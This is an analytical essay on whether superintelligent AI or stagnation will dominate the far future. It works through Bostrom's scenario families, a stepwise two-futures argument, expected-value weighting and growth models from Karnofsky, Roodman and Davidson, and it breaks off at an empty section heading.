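# Whether advanced AI will dominate the far future, or whether stagnation and other scenarios matter as much

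## The question and the argument that there are only two kinds of future

Philosophers, economists and a few natural scientists study humanity's long-run future, including how long civilisation might last, what could end it, and what people or their successors might become. Some writers in this field hold that technological progress will either stop or lead to artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people, and that the arrival of such AI would determine most of what happens afterwards. If so, anyone who cares about the distant future should think mainly about AI. Critics reply that this leaves out real possibilities, that other catastrophes deserve as much attention, or that the argument depends on too many doubtful steps.

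Lukas Gloor argued for prioritising AI in *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. Magnus Vinding replied paragraph by paragraph in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Both care about reducing suffering, so their disagreement probably has little to do with basic values. Most of it is about what the future could look like and what anyone can do now to influence it. In such disputes, the far future means the period from some centuries ahead until the last thing descended from our civilisation disappears.

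### What counts as transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky gave this definition in Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), as the grant-making organisation prepared to make AI risk a priority. He thought the comparison left a lot to judgement, so he added more detailed criteria. AI qualifies if it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives a change of that size. It also qualifies if it can do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people. Finally, it qualifies if a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of the change.

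Open Philanthropy later reported that most readers took the definition to mean something smaller than intended, partly because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" had got them used to more modest claims. Its staff plotted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than any produced by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

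The comparison with the industrial revolution is still loose, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what would make a change "comparable". The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), written by economists, makes one part of it more precise by adding that the transition would take much less time than its predecessors. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, draws a more useful distinction between general purpose technologies and rarer, revolutionary ones. General purpose technologies transform economies, armies and politics, but usually slowly and in a staggered way. AI would be revolutionary if it ended up replacing human labour in most domains.

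Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be a broader term. A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technological progress enormously while being bad at everything else. A surveillance system might transform society and still be less intelligent than the people who operate it. The argument that there are only two kinds of future depends on superintelligence, so evidence that AI will be transformative does not automatically support it.

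### Three meanings of "overwhelmingly important"

Someone who calls AI overwhelmingly important for the far future could be making any of these claims:

- AI will cause most of what happens later (the causal claim).
- Most of the value at stake depends on how AI turns out (the stakes claim).
- Effort spent on AI does the most good (the priority claim).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes close to the causal claim in *The Future of Humanity*, where he writes that artificial minds might dominate humanity's more distant future. So does Karnofsky in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, where one of his two meanings of the phrase is a transition after which humans as we know them are no longer the main force in world events.

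The causal claim can be true while the stakes claim is false. Suppose AI systems end up running the world, but competition among them leads to much the same society, equally good whichever company or country builds them first. AI would then cause nearly everything, but hardly any value would depend on how it turned out. The value would depend on whether civilisation survives long enough to build AI, so a nuclear war or a pandemic would matter more than any decision about AI's design. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, an essay addressed to people who give great weight to the far future, describes a related case. If some very good futures require transformative AI, they will be lost if it is never built, and somebody worried about that might sensibly work on the causes of economic decline.

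The stakes claim can likewise be true while the priority claim is false, because people may be unable to influence something that matters enormously. In *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky claims not only that significant events are coming, but also that people alive now could affect huge numbers of later people if they can find helpful actions. He calls that "a big 'if'", since many of the things people might do could make matters better or worse. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, asks whether an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution should change anyone's behaviour today. It is hard to say what a person in 1750 with perfect foresight of the steam age should have done about it. Open Philanthropy suggests that by 1810 the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been more or less guaranteed, though most of them had yet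 to happen.

In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding makes the practical version of this point, arguing that people who start from the premise that AI will dominate the future can reasonably end up with many different plans. Vinding adds that the premise does not even show that the best work is technical AI safety (engineering AI to behave as intended) or AI governance (the rules and institutions around it).

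Refuting the causal claim would not refute the priority claim either. When Karnofsky argued for making AI a priority in 2016, he relied on a probability of at least 10 per cent that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years. His argument did not require it to be likely. Much of the debate about whether AI "will" dominate the future therefore does not address what the funders were relying on.

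### How others have sorted the possibilities

Bostrom (2009), in a longer paper also called *The Future of Humanity*, proposes four families of scenario: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. This is a useful starting point for asking whether there are only two kinds of future, because Bostrom was not trying to reduce the number to two.

In the extinction family of scenarios, humanity dies out within a period Bostrom sets at about a hundred thousand years and leaves no meaningful successor. He lists AI as one possible cause, along with engineered viruses and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. Extinction is the most obvious kind of existential catastrophe, a term that also covers any other permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. A sufficiently horrible global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even if everyone survived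 it.

In recurrent collapse, civilisation keeps falling and recovering indefinitely. Bostrom finds this hard to defend as a long-run forecast, because the cause of the collapses would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that see it coming, yet never strong enough to kill everybody. AI has almost no role in such a future, though it might end the cycle if one of the civilisations got far enough to build it.

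In the plateau family, technology levels off for good. Bostrom gives little credence to a plateau at today's level, because it would mean that humanity reached its final condition just now, in the middle of the fastest change on record. A plateau somewhat higher up needs an explanation that blocks every route beyond it, AI included. That makes AI mostly the thing that never arrives. But Bostrom also mentions a very stable political system, propped up by surveillance and control of the population, that chooses to keep things as they are. AI could plausibly supply the surveillance. It would then be transformative in Karnofsky's sense and also the reason that progress stopped, which is awkward for anyone who wants AI and stagnation to be alternatives. (Stagnation, strictly, is a long period, from centuries upwards, in which technology and output per person barely advance. It need not be permanent.)

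Posthumanity is the most loosely defined of the four. A society reaches it by meeting any one of several conditions, which are a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, a large share of people with cognitive abilities more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum, near-complete control over what most people see and feel, psychological suffering becoming rare, or some other change just as deep. AI could lead there, and so could whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain's processing on a computer. The change could be gradual or abrupt. An abrupt change would involve something like explosive growth, with world output rising by about 30 per cent a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. The definition doesn't require AI, though, so a world of biologically ordinary people who live for six centuries would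 also count as posthuman.

Repeated collapse and recovery becomes less likely to continue as the period considered grows longer. Suppose each cycle has a 1 per cent chance of ending the pattern, through extinction or a breakthrough. The chance that the pattern survives 500 cycles is then 0.99 to the power of 500, about 0.7 per cent. It can go on for ever only if the chance of a break shrinks quickly enough from one cycle to the next. Bostrom thinks a plateau is somewhat more likely to last, because complete stasis is at least a consistent state of affairs, but its chances also fall as the horizon lengthens. The cumulative probabilities of extinction and of posthumanity can only rise. Over a long enough period, the four families therefore shrink towards these two. This pair differs from the one in the AI argument, because AI can lead to either extinction or posthumanity.

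Seth Baum and colleagues divide the long term differently, into four trajectories that Baum discusses in the interview *Baum on the Long-Term Future of Human Civilisation*. Civilisation might keep to the status quo, suffer a catastrophe, go through a technological transformation, or follow an astronomical trajectory and settle the solar system and beyond. None of these is specific to AI. On the status quo trajectory, AI would have to remain one tool among many. AI could cause the catastrophe, and it is an obvious candidate for driving a technological transformation, though radical biotechnology might do that too. Bostrom suggests in his shorter essay that machine intelligence, together with advanced nanotechnology, should make colonising space economical, which would support the astronomical trajectory.

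The two schemes overlap heavily, but they seem to differ on whether civilisation could collapse and never recover while humanity survives. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse of that kind. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022), a paper on how to detect alien technology, draws on Baum and colleagues to suggest that a catastrophe might destroy so much of civilisation's infrastructure, knowledge and resources that large-scale technology never comes back. This disagreement affects how much probability the "progress stops" branch deserves.

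Neither scheme could prove that there are only two kinds of future, because both sort futures by what happens to civilisation, and AI appears in most of the categories as a cause or an instrument. Baum's trajectories may also overlap, since a civilisation could be transformed by technology and later spread to other stars. Assigning probabilities that add up to one requires a partition, a division of all possible futures into categories that do not overlap and leave nothing out.

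### The argument, step by step

The two-futures argument offers a partition of that kind. Written out in full, it goes:

1. Technological development either effectively ceases before anyone builds superintelligence, or it continues.
2. If it continues, humanity eventually obtains every important capability that some possible technology could provide.
3. Superintelligence is possible, and it would provide such a capability.
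4. So either development ceases, or humanity eventually becomes able to build superintelligence.
5. If humanity becomes able to build superintelligence, someone builds it.
6. So either development ceases, or someone builds superintelligence.
7. The arrival of superintelligence settles most of what follows.
8. So either development ceases, or the far future is AI-centred.

An AI-centred future is one in which AI systems more capable than humans are the main influence on what happens, for good or ill. The broad sense of the term includes any outgrowth of information technology. In the narrow sense, one or a few AI systems with fixed goals take control.

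The opening disjunction is nearly a matter of logic, but "ceases" doesn't specify for how long. The economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (the initials stand for general purpose technology), thinks we will likely get transformative AI eventually, though falling population might cause a pause in innovation first. A world that stagnates for five hundred years and then builds superintelligence belongs in the AI branch. The other branch therefore has to mean that development stops permanently, which is a far stronger condition than stagnation. Recurrent collapse also fits that branch poorly, because research never ends but its results are repeatedly lost, and "effectively ceases" has to be stretched to cover this.

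Step 2 is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. He pictures the space of obtainable capabilities as a large box and research effort as sand poured into it. Funding one field over another changes which parts fill first and when, but if people keep pouring, the whole box fills. Even a neglected capability eventually takes only a tiny effort to develop, because tools and understanding improve elsewhere. Bostrom says the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort to reach, or people might continue research forever without developing something they could have developed. Economic growth also has physical limits, so research effort cannot keep increasing indefinitely.

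Another problem is that the conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular machines. If the capability in question is problem-solving far beyond today's experts, then heavily modified human brains might supply it, which would satisfy the conjecture without anything most people would call AI. Defenders can answer by using the broad sense of "AI-centred", but this makes their conclusion vaguer.

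The feasibility of superintelligence is probably the safest premise. Gloor argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had found the most efficient way to assemble matter into an intelligent system. Natural selection did not optimize for intelligence as such. Brains use energy, and larger heads at birth would have killed more mothers. Computer hardware carries signals millions of times faster than neurons do, a computer can fill a warehouse, and software is easy to copy and edit. Gloor adds that even if nobody ever works out how to design such a mind from scratch, engineers could copy a human brain into software, run many copies of a gifted researcher at high speed, and set them to work on AI. Anyone who believes that superintelligence will never come, short of a collapse, must therefore be confident that neither better software nor emulation can close the gap even as hardware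 keeps improving, which is a strong claim. Both routes assume that hardware does keep improving, so this premise depends on the one about continued development.

Step 5 is easy to leave out, but the argument fails without it because, as Bostrom himself says, obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it. Biologists could probably clone a human being by now, but as far as anyone knows nobody has. One reply is that a single builder is enough to create superintelligence, so everyone would have to abstain permanently. Bostrom argues similarly that if humanity gave up technological development altogether, the refusal would have to spread to every country and every underground movement, and then last for tens of thousands of years. He adds that the measures needed to enforce it, such as global surveillance or mind control, might change the human condition so much that the result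 would no longer be a plateau. The reply still has some force against a ban on superintelligence alone, but less than against a ban on all technological progress, because giving up one technology is a smaller step.

Everything up to step 6 could be true and AI might still not be overwhelmingly important. That conclusion also requires a different sort of claim, that superintelligence settles most of what follows. Bostrom writes in his shorter essay that creating superintelligent machines would be the most momentous event in human history, but momentous events can leave a great deal open. Farming changed nearly everything, yet it did not determine whether people ten thousand years later would live in democracies. For superintelligence to settle the future, it has to cause either an existential catastrophe or lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become very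 hard to change for a very long time. Gloor believes it plausibly would, because a superintelligence would guard its own goals more reliably than any human institution guards a constitution. Someone who accepts every earlier step but doubts this one should conclude that AI is coming but will determine much less of the future than people say.

### What a scenario weighs

Suppose the whole argument is sound. It still says nothing about how likely each branch is, or how much effort either deserves. For that, people who compare scenarios multiply three quantities:

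weight = probability × stakes × leverage

Probability is the credence that the scenario comes about. Stakes are the difference in value between the scenario's good and bad outcomes. Leverage is how much a unit of effort now changes the chance of the good outcome within the scenario.

The product of probability, stakes and leverage follows from ordinary expected value. Suppose a scenario has probability p and, if it happens, leads to a good outcome (value G) with chance q and a bad outcome (value B) with chance 1 − q. It contributes p × [qG + (1 − q)B] to the expected value of the future. If a unit of effort raises q by a small amount L and changes nothing else, that contribution grows by p × (G − B) × L, where p is the probability, G − B the stakes and L the leverage.

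Even if AI will probably dominate the future, the next unit of effort may be better spent on other futures, because its value also depends on the stakes and on its leverage, meaning how far it shifts the odds. Suppose AI-centred futures have a probability of 0.9 and all others 0.1, the stakes are equal, and effort has twenty times as much leverage in the non-AI futures. Multiplying probability by relative leverage gives a weight of 0.9 for AI-centred futures and 2.0 for the others, so the next unit of effort should go to the others. These numbers are invented, and many people would assign more leverage to AI-centred futures.

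Gloor's essay bases its conclusion on the size of the stakes and the stability of an AI's goals, which he describes as the ultimate lever on the future. Goal stability makes the results of successful effort last, which increases the difference between good and bad outcomes. This is not quite leverage as defined here, because it does not necessarily make success easier to achieve. A goal that no one can change later might be just as hard to get right beforehand.

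The formula also holds the probability of each scenario fixed, so it leaves out the value of making a scenario more or less likely. For example, a scenario defined as "an asteroid wipes out humanity" has the same good and bad outcomes, so its stakes and weight are zero, even though deflecting the asteroid might be extremely valuable. One fix is to define the scenario as "a large asteroid is on course for Earth", so that deflection and impact are its two outcomes. The other is to count the value of shifting probability between scenarios separately. The formula needs one of these fixes to give a meaningful weight to work that makes permanent stagnation less likely or changes whether anyone builds superintelligence.

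## Why present growth cannot last, and how AI could speed it up first

Many people expect the world economy to keep growing by a few per cent a year, as it has throughout living memory, while technology improves at a pace they can keep up with. This is the most natural candidate for a third kind of future, besides stagnation and superintelligence. It is a reasonable forecast for the next few decades, but physical limits prevent such growth from continuing into the far future. The history of growth also gives some reason to think a much faster period could come first.

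### Two per cent a year for 8,200 years

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, assumes that output grows by 2 per cent a year, roughly the recent rate in the richest economies and a little below the rate for the world as a whole. At that rate, output doubles every 35 years and multiplies by about 3 × 10^70 over 8,200 years. He calculates that the Milky Way contains at most about 5 × 10^69 atoms, using a high estimate of its mass and treating all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element. Every atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Nobody could fetch much matter from further away in that time, because even light needs far longer than 8,200 years to cross the galaxy.

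A similar calculation for energy, which Karnofsky also cites, reaches its limit sooner. If energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, it rises about tenfold every century, and people would need the sun's entire output within 1,400 years. The galaxy has about 100 billion stars, which is eleven more factors of ten, so after another 1,100 years, or 2,500 in total, people would need the output of all of them. He doesn't know whether the average star gives off as much energy as the sun, but an error of a factor of ten would move the date by only a century.

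So growth at today's rate has to slow within the next 10,000 years or so, but the slowdown need not be soon or abrupt. Five more centuries at 2 per cent would make the economy about 20,000 times larger than it is now, which is still far below the atom count. The growth rate could also drift down over thousands of years. At 1 per cent, the economy would take about 16,000 years to grow by a multiple as large as the atom count.

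The stagnation branch of the two-futures argument requires development to stop before anyone builds superintelligence, and the arithmetic also doesn't show whether that will happen. Five hundred years of ordinary growth would fund an enormous amount of research. A world that grows at 2 per cent a year, builds superintelligence and slows down much later belongs in the AI branch.

Karnofsky lists three things that could replace steady growth: stagnation, an explosion in which growth speeds up until it hits the limits, and collapse. A reader commenting on a forum copy of *This Can't Go On* objected that an economy can only get much bigger, get much smaller, stay about the same or do something else, so a list like this can't be much evidence of anything. That criticism of the list is fair, but the calculation still rules out steady growth continuing indefinitely, which many people implicitly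 consider more likely than not.

### Whether value has to track matter

The obvious objection is that people could perhaps keep getting 2 per cent richer each year without using more resources, since a better song or medicine may use no more material than a worse one.

In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky grants that an economy could conceivably reach several times today's world output per atom. To show what this would involve, he imagines an experience that the market values at 10^85 of today's dollars. The world currently produces a little under 10^14 dollars of output a year, so one person's experience would be worth about 10^71 of today's world economies. Someone who valued their own life at a year of world output and didn't mind risk would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If every atom in the galaxy were a person and they all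 took this gamble, they would probably all lose.

Karnofsky admits that the assumption about risk is shaky. Hardly anyone reasons about their own death that way, so the gamble mostly illustrates how large the number is. His second calculation works better. He supposes that the best second of somebody's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, which is absurdly generous, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a whole year of such seconds. At 2 per cent growth, the economy would reach that level in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky says 9,150 because he puts ten times too many seconds in a year, but the error changes little.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those people's years would have to be 20 billion times better again.

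Some commenters on *This Can't Go On* objected that gross domestic product (GDP) is a poor measure of what people care about. If cheap fusion power and universal manufacturing machines drove most prices to nearly zero, measured output would fall while people became better off. Conversely, people whose needs were all met might pay huge sums for trivial services, and GDP would soar with little real gain. Karnofsky responds by stipulating that he means real growth, a 2 per cent annual increase in whatever is valuable about today's output. This is reasonable, but it makes his conclusion about value, which nobody can measure, and the conclusion then puts almost no limit on how measured GDP could change.

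Moving the economy into software would postpone the limit without removing it. One commenter calculated that if the economy's information content grew by 2 per cent a year, it would reach the maximum the galaxy can physically hold after 12,395 years. Information isn't the same as value, a point made in another exchange in the thread, so this isn't proof either. Karnofsky says he never intended a mathematical proof. He asks what positive reason there is to expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to last another 10,000 years, and the objection doesn't give one.

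### How growth sped up in the past

Steady growth is also historically unusual, since growth has accelerated over the long run. In the data used in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) rises from 1.6 billion dollars in 10,000 BCE, in 1990 prices, to about 74 trillion dollars in 2019. The starting figure is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of 400 dollars each. Annual growth first passed 0.03 per cent around 5000 BCE. It took more than six thousand years to pass 0.3 per cent, around 1400, and about five hundred more to pass 3 per cent, soon after 1900.

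The standard explanation is a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and for most of history higher output meant more food and so more surviving children, who had ideas of their own. The loop gets stronger over time because any number of people can use the same idea at once, such as a method of ploughing, whereas only one farmer at a time can use a given plough.

In a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman uses a small example to show how reinvesting output can speed up growth. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it invests enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, as building a second copy of the economy would. Doubling the technology doubles output again, to four. The economy now has four times as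 much output to invest, so it adds four units to each input, raising each from two to six. Output rises to six times six, or 36, which is a ninefold increase compared with the fourfold increase in the first generation.

A one-line equation captures this:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here Y is output, a is a constant and b measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth rate. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, g = aY^b. If b is zero, growth is steady and exponential. If b is positive, a bigger economy grows faster. To solve the equation, note that Y^(−b) falls at the constant rate ab, so

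Y^(−b) = Y₀^(−b) − abt

where Y₀ is output today. The right-hand side reaches zero at t = Y₀^(−b)/(ab), and output is infinite at that moment. Since today's growth rate is g₀ = aY₀^b, the time left is 1/(g₀b) years. With g₀ at 3 per cent and b at 0.5, that comes to about 67 years.

| Years from now | Growth rate | Output (today = 1) | Output if growth stays at 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 1 |
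| 20 | 4.3% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 7.5% | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 30% | 100 | 6.0 |
| 66 | 300% | 10,000 | 7.2 |

After twenty years the accelerating economy is only about a tenth larger than the steady one, and its growth doesn't become explosive until year 60. A couple of decades of ordinary-looking growth is therefore weak evidence against this kind of curve, though a century or more of constant growth is stronger evidence.

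### Roodman's date, and why he doesn't believe it

Such curves have predicted badly before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They were evidently joking about the date. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and has since halved. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that a similar curve, fitted to world GDP from year 1 to 1973, reaches infinity on 23 July 2005.

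Roodman modelled growth more carefully than earlier researchers, who drew a smooth curve through the data and treated departures from it as errors. He borrowed methods from finance in which shocks accumulate, so a plague or a lucky invention in his model affects all later output. He hoped that allowing for chance would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable. His best estimate of b was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and starting from 2019 the median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years. The model gave a probability of about 10^−69 that output would never explode.

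The fit is good overall, with most historical figures between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. But Roodman also refitted the model using only the data available before each date and compared the next figure with the forecast. World product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high. The four figures since 1990 were all surprisingly low. If the model were right, the errors would be scattered at random, but they come in runs, which suggests that the industrial revolution was a break with the past and that something has slowed growth since.

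The 2047 date depends heavily on faster growth than the world economy actually had. By the formula above, with b at 0.55, growth in 2019 would have had to be about 6.5 per cent for output to go to infinity in 2047. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 per cent a year. Putting that rate into the formula moves the date to around 2070. The formula is only an approximation, because the full model also includes depreciation and chance.

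Roodman reads the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation stops applying at some earlier point, since infinite output would break the laws of physics. The equation assumes that innovations spread instantly. In reality they take time to spread, and that delay is enough to keep output finite, though possibly very large. He also ran a version in which the economy uses up natural resources faster than sunlight replenishes them, and output still took off but then crashed. He concludes that the long-run growth path is unstable and could turn sharply up or down, with AI as the most plausible cause of an upward break.

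*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) interprets the same history differently, dividing the past two million years into hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady growth rate. Each mode multiplied world product by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. A weak extrapolation, based on only three modes, suggests that a new mode could appear within a century, with output doubling in a matter of days. Unlike in Roodman's view, the growth rate doesn't rise as the economy expands, but stays steady until a new way of producing things arrives. A steady growth rate today is therefore roughly what we would see whether or not a jump is coming.

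The ancient data can't settle which reading is right, but there is some independent support for the feedback loop. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) reports that the economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from each other since about 10,000 BCE. Their order by technology in 1500 exactly matched their order by initial population, as the loop predicts. However, five regions is a small sample, and Eurasia may have led because it had better plants and animals to domesticate.

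### How the loop broke, and how AI could restore it

Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year without accelerating. Davidson attributes this mainly to the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries grow richer. From about 1880, rising output in the industrial countries made people richer and better educated but no longer led them to have more children, so it stopped driving population growth. Economic growth continued because the number of researchers still rose, but it no longer sped up.

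If this is right, it accounts for the strongest evidence against acceleration, which is 120 years of steady growth. The equation assumes that more output leads to more workers, so it should fail when that isn't true. But if growth depends on a growing number of researchers, it should slow as population growth slows, and a shrinking population could bring it close to a halt. Davidson thinks a slowdown is the most likely outcome this century unless AI advances a great deal.

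AI could restore the link between output and labour by making labour something that people can build. If a company sold robots that could do anything a human worker can do, at lower cost, investors could turn output into more robots, which would produce more output and ideas, which would pay for more robots. Labour would again grow with output, as it did before 1880, and the default expectation is that growth would accelerate again. Models that economists built to explain steady growth in the twentieth century also predict this acceleration if machines can replace workers well enough. In many of these models, enough capital must be able to replace any given worker, but the machines don't have to be exact substitutes.

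Davidson mentions whole brain emulation, artificial wombs and genetic engineering as other ways, besides AI, to make the workforce expand with output. A growth explosion would therefore not guarantee an AI-centred future in the narrow sense, and perhaps not even in the broad sense, although brain emulations would count as an outgrowth of information technology.

### Ideas that get harder to find

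The first serious obstacle is that progress keeps requiring more research effort. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for decades, but the rate of progress has stayed constant. If each discovery makes the next one harder, the feedback loop might die out even with unlimited AI workers.

A simplified version of Roodman's model shows what this depends on. Suppose output rises by 1 per cent. Investment catches up, and the inputs that people can make out of output also rise by 1 per cent. If those inputs have a weight of s in production, they add a further s per cent to output. The extra output also pays for more research. Call β the percentage by which research spending has to rise to keep technology advancing at the same pace after technology has improved by 1 per cent. One per cent more research then supports a level of technology about 1/β per cent higher, which adds 1/β per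 cent to output. So the original 1 per cent has produced another s + 1/β per cent, and growth accelerates if

s + 1/β > 1

Below that threshold, each round of the loop is smaller than the last, and growth relies on something outside the loop, such as a rising population.

In his illustration, Roodman gives machines and buildings, people, and people's skills a weight of 0.3 each, with natural resources making up the rest. He sets β at about 4, adapting an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of how fast research became harder in the United States between 1930 and 2015. When output no longer leads to more people, only capital and skills grow with output, so the sum is 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85 and growth doesn't accelerate. If AI workers take the place of people and can be built like any other machine, the sum is 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 and growth accelerates. On these weights, ideas would have to become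 harder to find much faster than in the American estimate, with β above 10, to stop the acceleration by themselves.

This is a good reply to the objection as people usually state it, and Davidson reaches the same conclusion from a wider set of models. But the margin isn't large. The sum passes 1 only when the reproducible inputs have a combined weight above 0.75, which requires AI to take over at least half of the weight that people have in the model. The calculation also assumes that machines can replace missing workers fairly easily throughout the economy, which sceptics about automation deny.

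The same test applies to the idea that AI could speed up AI research by itself, without the wider economy growing first. AI systems would write better AI software, which would then do better research. This loop can run quickly because, as Naudé (2026) notes in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, AI models can be copied instantly and can design their successors without waiting for a new generation of people to grow up. But if the stock of computer chips stays fixed, s is zero and the loop accelerates only if β is below 1, meaning that research gets harder more slowly than the systems doing it improve. The economy-wide figure of 4 would rule this out, but an average across the American economy is weak evidence about AI software, which might be much easier to improve than the average technology. Measurements of how much time AI saves researchers alone can't show whether the loop accelerates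 either, because they show the size of one round of improvement, and acceleration depends on whether the next round is bigger.

### Tasks that resist automation

Philippe Aghion and colleagues modelled an economy in which some tasks are essential but hard to improve. As Davidson describes the result, a single essential task that nobody can automate is enough to prevent explosive growth. Even a technically easy task could prevent it if people wanted a human to do it, as many would want a human carer.

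To see how such a bottleneck limits growth, suppose a unit of output takes 100 hours of work spread over many tasks, all of them necessary, and AI takes over 90 of those hours at negligible cost. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, output can rise at most tenfold, which is equivalent to almost nine years of growth at 30 per cent a year. An economy could therefore grow for about a decade at a rate that would seem explosive to people living through it, then slow down because people still had to do the last tenth of the work. This would easily be transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, and it would leave human labour scarce and highly paid.

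Davidson replies that people might eventually automate every essential task or reorganise work to do without the ones they can't automate, and that growth could rise a lot for a time even if they do neither. The second reply is stronger, because the first assumes the point in dispute. He also concludes from Aghion's model that automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily. Growth stays high only if machines take over more tasks every year until none are left.

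Manual work is an obvious bottleneck for AI, since software can't do physical tasks itself. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI could first raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers. It roughly attributes this to a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling from people moving into manual jobs. After that, growth would depend on how fast robots can build robots. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years, which is about 12 per cent a year. At 30 per cent a year, it would double in a little over two and a half years. The current pace shows how much production would have to speed up, but it isn't a limit, because it reflects what today's robots can do and what buyers will pay for them.

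### Experiments, materials and energy

Even perfect automation might not produce 30 per cent growth, because new drugs need trials, new mines need digging, governments may restrict what AI systems can do, and people take time to adjust to change. Davidson finds these objections partly convincing but admits that he spent very little time on them. He puts the chance that a bottleneck of this kind prevents 30 per cent growth at under half.

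Some of his reasons are weaker than others. He observes that firms sometimes grow by 30 per cent a year and that bacteria can double in ten minutes. But a growing firm hires workers and buys supplies from a much larger economy that is growing slowly, and the bacteria have ideal conditions. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5 per cent a year from 1979 to 2018, but largely by adopting existing technology from elsewhere. These examples show that no general law forbids fast growth in complicated systems, but they fall well short of showing that the world economy could grow that fast. His argument from incentives is better. Whoever removed the bottlenecks would become enormously rich, and a single country willing to do so would be enough to start the process, although it would have to become a large part of the world economy before it noticeably raised global growth.

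Energy is the one bottleneck where physics lets us roughly estimate how much growth is possible. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Naudé, restating a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, finds that if energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year from its present 18 terawatts, waste heat will raise the Earth's average surface temperature to the boiling point of water in about 414 years, even if none of the energy comes from fossil fuels. He then supposes that a superintelligence raises economic growth to 35 per cent a year and that energy use grows nine-tenths as fast. The paper gives both 26 and 30 years for the oceans to boil in this case, but its assumptions imply 30.

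Naudé treats waste heat from explosive growth as a danger of superintelligence. The arithmetic is sound, but it better supports the conclusion that waste heat would limit how long explosive growth could last on the Earth's surface, without preventing it from starting. Boiling the oceans would take about 12,000 times today's energy use. By the same simple formula, a hundredfold increase would warm the surface by only about 1°C, and energy use would take around fifteen years to grow that much at his explosive rate. Growth could continue past the heat limit if output became far less dependent on energy or the heaviest computing moved into space.

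### How likely an explosion is

Economists who have been asked about growth to 2100 don't expect explosive growth. In the survey that Davidson considers the most thorough, the average forecast for growth in world output per person was 2.1 per cent a year, and every respondent thought it at least 90 per cent likely that the average would stay below 5 per cent. He discounts this somewhat, because the organisers showed respondents growth figures for the twentieth century only, didn't mention AI and didn't ask about outcomes with less than a 10 per cent chance. Respondents also rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. But the gap between these forecasts and explosive growth is so wide that the way the questions were asked probably doesn't explain all of it.

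Davidson also accepts that signs of explosive growth should appear first in parts of the economy, and that William Nordhaus looked for them in economic statistics and found none. In 2021 Davidson took this as a reason to doubt that such growth would arrive within about twenty years. The statistics Nordhaus used predate the recent surge in AI, so they can't show whether such signs have appeared since.

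Davidson estimates a more than 10 per cent chance of explosive growth this century. He multiplies a chance of more than 30 per cent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that growth then explodes. The first number depends on forecasts of when AI will arrive. The second depends on the bottlenecks, and it limits the total even if advanced AI is very likely to arrive. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of getting AI that could do every job, but kept Davidson's one third, would put the chance of explosive growth at only 30 per cent.

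An explosion would also be short by historical standards. Using the atom count again, Karnofsky finds that an economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for about 20. Growth would then have to slow to almost nothing, with technology close to whatever its limits are. Output and technology would barely advance for centuries, which meets the definition of stagnation, but AI would already have transformed the world.

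## How stagnation could come about and how long it would last

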